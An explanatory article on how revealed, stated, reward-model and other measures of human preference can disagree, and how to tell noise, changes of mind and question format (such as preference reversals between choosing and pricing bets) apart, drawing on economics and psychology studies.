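# Choosing between methods of measuring human preferences when they disagree

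## The main methods and what each assumes

Researchers can find out what a person prefers in three main ways. They can watch what the person does, ask the person, or train a model on the person's feedback and use its scores. Each is an elicitation method, a procedure that turns what someone does or says into a claim about what they prefer. Economists, psychologists, health agencies and technology companies use such methods, and sometimes two methods give very different answers about the same person.

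Suppose a woman watches short videos for two hours every night, gives most of them a thumbs-up, and says in a survey that she wants to watch less. The app should offer her more videos if it goes by her viewing time, and fewer if it goes by her survey answer. Her thumbs-up ratings suggest that it has at least picked good videos. The app's operator has to act on one of these measures or some mixture of them.

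Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company that cares only about its users' happiness can still make them worse off if it takes what they do as a record of what they want. They compare the company to a party host whose guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will put it somewhere else.

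### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "this person prefers X to Y". "I want to watch less" compares two kinds of evening, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single video. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people can judge the same thing differently on its own and beside an alternative. For example, the woman could approve of every video she sees and still prefer an evening without them.

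Utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean an amount of pleasure, and derived preferences from that. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists now start from preferences and choose numbers to fit them.

The older meaning of utility, the pleasure or pain an outcome brings, has survived in psychology. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility and distinguish it from decision utility, the weight of an outcome in a person's decisions. They illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him,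 but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

### What the methods are

A revealed preference is one inferred from a person's choices or other behaviour. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, proposing that economists define preference by choice and leave out mental states. Its core requirement is consistency, as Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*. Someone who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not.

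A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question, such as a survey item or a request for written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat such an answer, either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Either way, the answer needs interpreting, because people may not answer honestly and the wording of the question can sway them. Even an honest answer can be vague. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says she enjoys articles about tennis. She might follow the professional circuit or want to improve her serve.

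A reward model is trained on human feedback to score each outcome or AI response by how much people prefer it. The feedback usually comes from raters who see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. Most reward models pool the judgements of many raters, but a company could fit one to a single person's feedback.

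The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning social media feeds with what users say they want, lists likes with clicks and watch time as behavioural signals, from which algorithms infer revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues count a user's ratings of content as stated preferences. So the woman's thumbs-up is revealed or stated depending on the source, and a company could also train a reward model on it. Knowing its category therefore helps very little in deciding how far to trust it.

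Reported experience is what people say about how something feels, during it or afterwards. The timing makes a difference. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopy patients in Toronto who rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. The average of the ratings for the worst moment and the last moments predicted the later judgement well (a correlation of 0.67). The length of the procedure varied a great deal but had almost no correlation with that judgement (0.03).

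The other measure is the preferences a person would have after informed reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines these as what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation, "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood" and without errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, but researchers can approach them by informing people and seeing what they then choose. However, a little information often has no effect. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, cite a two-page survey that taught employees about the money their employer would add to their retirement savings. The survey did not lead those outside the plan to join, even though some were turning down free money.

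### Observation, response model, target

Each of these methods has three parts: an observation, which is the recorded behaviour or answer; a response model, which is an assumption about how the person's preferences produced that observation; and a target, which is what the method is meant to measure. Beshears and colleagues build their version of revealed preference in much this way. They combine a model of behaviour, including mistakes, with explicit premises about which motives in the model deserve respect. For example, an economist might count a saver's caution about risk as a real preference and her impatience as an error.

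For the woman with the videos, the parts might look like this.

| Method | Observation | Response model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Two hours of viewing a night | She keeps watching as long as the next video is worth more to her than stopping | What she will choose to watch |
| Stated preference | "I want to watch less" | She knows her own view and reports it honestly | Her considered judgement of the habit |
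| Reward model | Thumbs-up on single videos | The more she likes a video, the likelier she is to approve it | Which videos she will rate well |
| Reported experience | Ratings of her mood while watching | She uses the rating scale in the same way every night | How the viewing feels |
| Informed reflection | Her verdict after seeing her own viewing figures and thinking them over | Reflection removes mistakes and adds none | What she would want if she were calm and fully informed |

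The target is the part people most often leave unstated. Li and colleagues stated theirs. They gave 388 participants five minutes each to convey their preferences by labelling examples, writing a paragraph or answering questions from the language model GPT-4. They then tested how well a model using that material predicted the same person's answers to new cases. Answering questions often worked better than the other two methods. The comparison had a clear result because every method had the same target, agreement with the person's own later answers. The company with the video app has no agreed target, and its engineers may also use watch time for reasons that have little to do with measurement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who used social media thought that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms'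 business, not because they reflect what users value.

Two methods can therefore conflict for three reasons. One of them may be noisy. For example, the woman may have answered the survey after a bad night's sleep and would answer differently next week. A response model may be wrong. Or the methods may have different targets, in which case both results can be correct, since "she will watch for two hours tomorrow" and "she thinks two hours is too much" do not contradict each other.

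A wrong response model can badly distort conclusions about preferences. Beshears and colleagues report on four American companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in. An economist who treated enrolment as a direct measure of the preference for saving would have to conclude that the new enrolment procedure had made employees want to save much more for retirement.

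Kleinberg and colleagues replace the usual response model for viewing with one that has two parts. After each video, the viewer still wants another with probability q. With probability p, the video appeals to impulse, and she goes on to the next one whether she wants it or not. On these assumptions, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) videos, the ones she wanted plus the ones that impulse added. A viewer with q = 0.9 and p = 0 watches ten videos on average and wants all of them, while a viewer with q = 0.5 and p = 8/9 also averages ten but wants only two. A company that records only average session length cannot tell these viewers apart.

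It is often hard to tell which of the three causes is at work. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the articles they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their listed interests, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because two simulations of pure chance gave 62% and 55%. The overlap between listed categories and top clicked categories averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists), compared with 0.16 and 0.14 by chance. The paper's explanation is that listed interests capture a reader's main orientation while clicks also vary with the situation, which would mean the two methods have different targets. That is plausible, but readers who click out of idle curiosity, or who filled in the list carelessly, could produce similar figures.

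### The logit response model

One response model turns up in economics and machine learning alike. Economists call it the logit, and people who train reward models call it the Bradley-Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the utilities are equal, and rises towards 100% as A's utility increases relative to B's. Suppose the woman often has to choose between a cooking video and a prank video, and picks cooking 75% of the time. If d is the utility gap, then 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = 0.75, so exp(−d) = 1/3 and d = ln 3, about 1.10. If she picked cooking 90% of the time, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.20.

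To fit a reward model, developers run this calculation backwards over many comparisons, adjusting the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that such data can fix only the differences between scores, and only for the kinds of options that people compared. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score is not an absolute measure of value, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes. This is a serious gap for the video app, because if the woman only ever compares one video with another, her choices carry no information about whether she would rather close the app.

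The formula also makes an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by supposing that the difference a person perceives between two options varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, centred on the true gap. The 1.10 therefore measures that gap in units of the woman's own inconsistency. But the data would look the same if she always preferred cooking and tapped at random half the time. She would pick cooking every time she paid attention and half the time she didn't, which also gives 75%. In that case, the figure would show which video she prefers but not how strongly. The 75% alone is not enough to tell which assumption is right.

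### Preferences that exist beforehand and preferences made in answering

The methods so far assume that there is a utility u(A) to measure. Standard theories of rational choice also assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference yield the same ordering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence against this assumption, including experiments in which people chose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Slovic contrasts these results with weighing, where the same object comes out heavier whether two objects are placed on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing or rating each one is like using the sliding scale, but with preferences the two methods often disagree.

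Procedure invariance requires equivalent questions to reveal the same preference. If the woman would choose an evening with one hour of viewing over an evening with two, she should also put a higher price on the one-hour evening. Her viewing time and her survey answer can differ without violating the principle, because they don't answer the same question.

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while they answer, so the method partly shapes what it measures. He opens with a joke, used earlier by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires, who illustrate three views of preferences. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and people might likewise read their preferences with some error, as they would body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, and people might simply know their preferences, as they know the multiplication table. The third says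 pitches are nothing until he calls them, and people might have no definite preference until somebody asks. Slovic thinks the research fits the third view best, though he applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, an example from Beshears and colleagues, is probably not constructing a preference.

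The woman probably knows whether she likes cooking videos, but she may never have considered how much of her evening they should take up before the survey asked. Her answer may depend on what the survey brought to mind. If she already had a settled preference, two incompatible answers to the same question mean that at least one measurement went wrong, and better measurement should show which. But if she formed each answer on the spot, there may be no earlier preference for another measurement to find. Some surveys ask people to put a price on wetlands or clean air. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted the designers of these surveys to stop assuming that respondents already have a value to report, and to take them through the separate considerations one by one until they had built a value they could defend.

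## Checking that the disagreement is more than noise

An analyst can check whether noise explains a disagreement between two methods by putting both results on a common scale, repeating each method, and comparing the gap between the methods with how much each method's results vary across repeats.

To compare "I want to watch less" with the minutes in the video app's log, the operator could ask the woman how many minutes a night she would like to spend on the app. Suppose she answers 60 and the log shows an average of 120 for that week. When the operator repeats the question in other weeks, her answers have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 25 minutes, and her weekly viewing averages have a standard deviation of 20. With one answer and one week of viewing, noise alone would typically produce a gap of √(25² + 20²), or about 32 minutes, so a gap of 60 could still be chance.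 If the averages over eight weeks are also 60 and 120, noise would typically account for only about 11 minutes, and the gap is almost certainly real.

Researchers often don't repeat their measurements. *Context matters*, which compares ways of measuring people's willingness to take risks, lists 23 earlier comparisons of this kind, and 16 of them gave each person only one task per method. Nobody can tell from such data whether results differ because the methods conflict or because the same method can give a person different results on different days.

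Converting results to a common scale can itself add to the disagreement. Economists often convert choices between gambles into a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person prefers safe options. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* did this for four tasks, and the estimates differed significantly for every pair of tasks except one. But the conversion assumes a particular formula for utility, which could account for some of the difference. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, avoided that assumption by using simple counts of people's choices.

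### Reliability and convergent validity

Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same result when repeated on the same person. Convergent validity is how closely different methods meant to measure the same thing agree. Researchers usually express both as correlations across many people. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) gives the conventional minimums as 0.8 between two uses of one method a week or two apart, and 0.5 between two different methods.

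Low reliability limits how well two methods can agree. Suppose each score is a true value plus random error, and the errors in method A have nothing to do with those in method B. The errors make both sets of scores more spread out without making them move together, so the correlation shrinks. If reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people, then

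observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two methods with a reliability of 0.5 each would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. This is called the correction for attenuation.

Reliability in this sense also depends on how much people differ from one another. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that psychologists designed many laboratory tasks to produce strong average effects, which leaves little variation between people and so lowers reliability. A task can therefore have low reliability even if each person's results barely change when they repeat it. For a decision about one person, the spread of that person's repeated answers is a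 better guide than a published reliability figure.

### How much of the conflict over risk is noise

The largest test of this kind concerns risk preference, or a person's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys. They sorted the measures into three types, and the table gives the averages for each type. The last column applies the correction to those averages, so its values are only approximate.

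| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Correlation with others of its type | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness to take risks | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural tasks | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

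The behavioural tasks are so noisy that they could hardly agree with each other better than they do, but noise is a poor explanation for the disagreement between types of measure. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Self-described willingness has a reliability of 0.61 and a behavioural task 0.25, which caps the correlation between them at √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.1 for this noise therefore raises it only to about 0.26. Between the two kinds of self-report, the cap is about 0.60, and the same correction raises 0.1 to about 0.17.

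Bagaïni and colleagues also looked at which pairs of measures agreed best. The measures' reliability explained under 1% of the variance in agreement. Whether both measures were of the same type explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as gambling or health, explained 11.2%. The 1% figure only covers differences between pairs, so noise could still be lowering all the correlations at once, but the corrected figures make it unlikely that this is the main problem.

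Bokern and colleagues reached a similar result with 4,282 Dutch adults, using duplicate measurements to remove the noise. The correction raised correlations among revealed preference methods, which here meant choices with real money at stake, from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88. It raised correlations among stated preference methods from 0.35–0.62 to 0.53–0.94. Correlations between revealed and stated methods rose only from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. The problem also extends beyond risk. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* found very little agreement among behavioural measures of how readily people try unknown options.

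Sometimes, though, much of the disagreement is noise. Zhu and colleagues measured how people feel about gambles with unclear odds in two ways. One method finds the certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person would accept in place of the gamble. The other finds the matching probability, the exact chance of winning that she would accept in place of the unclear one. When participants did each task once, the two results correlated at only 0.05 to 0.17, and matching probabilities measured nine days apart correlated at 0.20 to 0.24. In a later experiment with new participants, the researchers averaged seven versions of each task. The reliability of matching probabilities rose to between 0.50 and 0.61, and the correlation between the two methods rose to between 0.36 and 0.46 for gambles and between 0.49 and 0.67 for similar questions about medical treatments. A choice between the methods after one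 use of each would therefore have rested largely on noise.

The same experiment shows that the correction can overshoot. For one version of the medical questions, the reliabilities were 0.64 and 0.55, which implies a ceiling of about 0.59, yet the two methods correlated at 0.67 in the second session. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 1.13, which is impossible. This can happen because reliabilities are estimates, and because two tasks done in one sitting can share errors, for example if the participant is in an unusually cautious mood. A corrected correlation close to 1 is good evidence that noise explains the conflict, but it is too imprecise to interpret to two decimal places.

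### Noise or a change of mind

People also give different answers on different days because they have changed their minds. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and around 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs. In the larger study, only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent.

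Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. On the controversial pairs in the second study, they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, against 9 to 10). They also changed their answers more often when their own weighting of the features put the two patients close together than when it put one clearly ahead, as the logit model predicts. Some participants may also have been indifferent, in which case both answers fit the same preference.

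Boerstler and colleagues then compared whole sessions by fitting a statistical model to each session's choices and using it to predict the choice in every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study). Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73–75%. The researchers also simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, and the models fitted to their choices agreed on only about 88% of pairs. So the fitting accounts for about 12 points of disagreement, and participants' inconsistency for roughly another 8. An analyst with two elicitation methods can use the results of each to predict the same set of choices, then check whether the two methods agree less than two runs of a single method do.

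Inconsistency of this sort can have several sources, and Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated three of them in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. A person's answers can be noisy, especially in close calls. The weights she gives to different considerations can fluctuate. Or her view can change permanently, as when she drops or adds considerations or revises her values.

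In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for these patterns in 404 people who made kidney decisions over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also tracked whether the model that best fitted each person's choices changed between sessions. Compared with the median participant, 147 people were steadier on both measures and 153 were less steady on both. Another 55 changed their answers more often, but their models stayed fairly stable, which looks like noise around a settled view. The remaining 49 gave steadier answers but shifted more in how they weighed the features.

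People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to use their later answers, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, which would favour the earlier ones. It is rarely possible to tell which from the choices alone, so the paper recommends also asking people for their reasons.

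Timing offers a partial clue. Random error should be about as large after a day as after a year, whereas real changes add up. Bagaïni and colleagues used this to separate the two, with a formula that can be written as

correlation between results t years apart = R × (1 − C × (1 − Sᵗ))

Here R is the reliability, C is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and S is how stable that changeable part is from one year to the next. At t = 0 the correlation is R, and any shortfall from 1 is noise. With R = 0.61 and, for illustration, C = 0.5 and S = 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten. In the kidney study with 404 people, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time gap). This may reflect some real change within two weeks, but fatigue building up over the sessions could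 also have contributed.

### Reliable measures of the wrong thing

Bagaïni and colleagues found that reported smoking was the most reliable kind of measure, with a reliability of 0.91. It may still be a poor measure of risk preference, because addicted people keep smoking whatever their appetite for risk. Dangerous driving also depends on opportunity, since someone with a car has more chances to do it than someone without one. Repeating the question would not reveal either problem. Likewise, the woman may watch for two hours every night because the app starts the next video automatically.

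Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, used data from about 13,000 people to compare six self-assessments with choices for real money. Even after they corrected for noise, four of the six self-assessments were more closely related to a task meant to measure a different preference than to the task meant to measure the same one. For example, people's ratings of their own risk tolerance were more closely related to how much they gave away in an altruism task than to their choices between risky options. The researchers treat the paid choices as the standard, as is conventional in this field, but those choices can also reflect things other than the preference being measured. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* notes that in some tasks the option with the best average payoff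 is also the risky one. People who are good with numbers tend to choose that option for its payoff, so such a task can make them look fond of risk.

Two measures that agree closely may still not be interchangeable, because they can have opposite relationships with a third variable. Chapman and colleagues construct an example in which two measures correlate at 0.9, yet one correlates at about 0.22 with, say, income, and the other at about −0.22.

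### What to do with the result

If each method's results vary as much between repeats as the two methods differ from each other, the analyst has not yet established a conflict and needs more repeats. If a single use of a method has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k uses has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four uses would raise a reliability of 0.25 to 0.57, and averaging twelve would raise it to 0.80.

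A corrected correlation near 1 means the two methods rank people in almost the same order. If the analyst needs only a ranking, they can choose between the methods on cost and reliability. But correlations don't reflect differences in level. If every user of the app wanted to watch exactly half as much as they do, viewing time and stated wishes would correlate perfectly, and the operator would still have to decide how much video to offer.

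If a person's answers drift over time, the analyst should ask her what changed, and prefer the newer answer if she has learned or reconsidered something, but not if she was tired. If her answers are unstable only on close calls, she may be indifferent, and then either option will suit her. The choice may still matter to others, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, since the kidney patients are certainly not indifferent. If her answers keep shifting with no pattern, she may be constructing a preference each time, and it makes more sense to help her form one than to average her answers.

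If each method gives consistent results but the two still differ widely, more data of the same kind will not help, whether the conflict is between viewing time and a survey or between ratings and rankings of AI responses. Comparing their predictive accuracy may help, provided both are meant to measure the same thing. The analyst should first check the wording and format of the questions, because a small difference in either can reverse the answer.

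## When the form of the question changes the answer

Two ways of asking for the same preference can produce opposite answers, even from someone who answers both carefully. The best-known case involves bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
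- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe bet (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2). Suppose a student says he would rather play the safe bet, but later names $3.80 as the lowest price at which he would sell it and $6 as the lowest for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because he chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. In principle, a trader could sell him the long shot for $6, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.80. The student would be $2.20 poorer and own neither bet, and his answers imply that he should be willing to repeat the trades.

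In the first experiment, 173 students chose from 12 such pairs and priced the bets about an hour later. The published figures cover six pairs that had no bets in common, and the other six gave almost identical results. On those six pairs, 127 students (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it. Students rated their preferences as just as strong when they later reversed them, so indifference alone doesn't explain the reversals.

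A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, suggested why. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the relative size of the prizes did not predict which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no obvious starting point. One student defended his price for a long shot by noting that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. He said he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

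### Why paying people did not remove reversals

Participants in those two experiments never played the bets, so they had little reason to work out exact prices. Economists prefer methods that are incentive compatible, which means a person does best by answering truthfully. For prices, they usually use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant states a minimum selling price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the participant plays the bet.

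The seller's stated price determines whether he sells the bet but not how much he receives, so he cannot gain by misstating what it is worth to him. Suppose it is worth $4. If he says $6 and the offer is $5, he keeps a $4 bet when he could have had $5. If he says $3 and the offer is $3.50, he sells the bet for 50 cents less than it is worth to him.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used this procedure with 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and gave each answer three times. Six of them reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then pressed these eleven to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

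Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran a more determined test, which they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible reasons to dismiss the effect, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid participants, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for task order. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, give a reversal rate of 35% for one of these paid experiments. Across the replications they pooled, the rate was 40.9% without payment and 36.2% with it.

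The likely reason is that payment rewards people for reporting a value but does not help them work it out. Someone pricing a 33% chance of $16 can start at $16, adjust down too little, and sincerely report a price that is too high.

Practice in a market can eliminate preference reversals. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) reports the usual reversals in the first round of an auction, but they disappeared after five rounds with feedback. Slovic notes that the markets that eliminated reversals combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or only how to give consistent answers.

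### Circular choices or faulty prices

A reversal alone does not show that choosing and pricing measure different things. The student's preferences might be intransitive, or circular, so that he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. His prices would then accurately reflect unusual preferences. Or procedure invariance might fail, meaning that the price he states for a bet differs from the amount at which he would switch from the bet to cash in a direct choice.

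*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) separated these explanations by adding a fixed sum of money to each pair of bets as a third option. Participants chose between the two bets, chose between each bet and the sum, and priced both bets. The student priced the bets at $3.80 and $6, so a sum of $5 would be informative.

| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
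|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | His choices are circular |
| $5 | $5 | He priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | He priced the safe bet too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both prices are out of line with his choices |

Participants reversed their preferences between 40% and 50% of the time. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals occurred because participants overpriced the long shot.

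"Too high" here means only that the price is higher than the choices imply, and the experiment does not show that choices are the better measure. The payment scheme also leaves some doubt about the size of the errors. Participants had an even chance of playing the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices, not the amounts, affected which bet they played.

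Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, the tendency to give a feature more weight when the answer is in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when they price a bet. When researchers replaced cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The remaining reversals suggest that scale compatibility is only part of the explanation. Reversals also occur without risk. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

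If the units of an answer contribute to preference reversals, asking for a probability instead of a price should reduce them. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, gave participants cash and asked what chance of winning a prize would persuade them to give it up. Reversals were less common than with dollar prices. However, people whose answers contained more errors sometimes reversed less, so answers that agree with choices don't prove that people thought carefully.

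An analyst can test for scale compatibility by keeping the options the same and changing the units of the answer. If the preferred option changes, neither format is reliable as a neutral measure of what the person wants. The same check is useful when a health agency asks people to value an illness in years of life or in risk of death, or when a company collects both ratings and rankings of AI responses.

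### Random choice as a rival explanation

A rival account holds that people have one stable preference and make random mistakes in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version. Let q be the share of people who truly prefer the safe bet, r the error rate in choosing and s the error rate in pricing. The share who choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher should then be

b = q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)r(1 − s)

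The first term covers people who prefer the safe bet and make a mistake only in pricing. The second covers people who prefer the long shot and make a mistake only in choosing. Let c be the share with the opposite reversal, a the share who favour the safe bet both times and d the share who favour the long shot both times. Working out those shares in the same way and solving for q gives

q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

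In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But q(1 − q) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when q is one half, so no combination of true preferences and error rates in this model can produce those results.

Berg and colleagues found that the model does fit data from experiments in which participants saw the bets played out, even without payment. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has three unknowns and only three independent percentages to match, so it fits perfectly whenever the equations have a valid solution. Berg and colleagues had already argued in *Preference Reversals* (2010) that payment changes the pattern of reversals much more than their number. In their pooled data, the gap between the share choosing the safe bet and the share pricing it higher fell from about 21 percentage points without payment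 to 13 with it.

Random variation in choices can also make unbiased people look biased. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people who are equally likely to choose either of two bets and have the same break-even sum for both, but whose choices vary more with the long shot. When offered a somewhat larger sum instead of a bet, they still choose the long shot 27% of the time, but the safe bet only 7%. About 12 or 13 of them would make circular choices in the direction of the usual reversal, and only two or three in the other direction.

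To allow for this, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people make the same choices repeatedly. The safe bet was an 80% chance of £12 and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and each of a range of sure sums four times. The researchers used the choices involving sure sums to infer what each bet was worth to each person. Participants also valued each bet directly four times, using an incentive-compatible procedure.

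When the researchers compared people's choices between the bets with the inferred values, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. With the directly stated values, 118 people reversed, 117 of them in the usual direction. In the most extreme cases, 85 people typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. The long shot's average value was £18.32 when participants stated it directly and £6.55 when the researchers inferred it from choices. The safe bet's average was £8.87 when stated and £8.18 when inferred.

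Random choice can explain most of the inconsistency among people's choices, but not the gap between choosing and pricing. Each method also gave fairly consistent results on its own. Direct values for two different long shots correlated at 0.915, while direct and inferred values for the same long shot correlated at only 0.165. Collins and James found that randomness played a larger role when people answered in probabilities, and that a model of random choice could then account for the remaining reversals.

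Repeating both tasks distinguishes the explanations. If reversals become about equally common in both directions, or disappear when the analyst averages the answers, the first results were too noisy to discredit either method. If reversals remain more common in one direction, the format affects the answers, but the data still don't show which answer is right. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call choices the true preferences, but they warn that governments relying on stated prices could fund projects that citizens would reject in a direct choice. When the decision at hand is between two options, asking people to choose directly has the advantage of resembling that decision.

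### Buying and selling prices

The operator of the video app could ask the woman how much she would pay for a feature that closes the app after an hour. If she already had the feature, the operator could ask how much she would want to be paid to give it up. The second amount would probably be higher. Economists call the first amount willingness to pay and the second willingness to accept.

A 2002 meta-analysis by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods without a market, and found that the use of hypothetical questions cannot fully explain the gap.

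Some of the gap between what a person would pay for a good and what she would demand to give it up is legitimate. Her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand, and this matters most when money cannot easily buy a substitute. The two questions also start from different positions, since she lacks the good in one and owns it in the other, so procedure invariance does not require the same answer to both.

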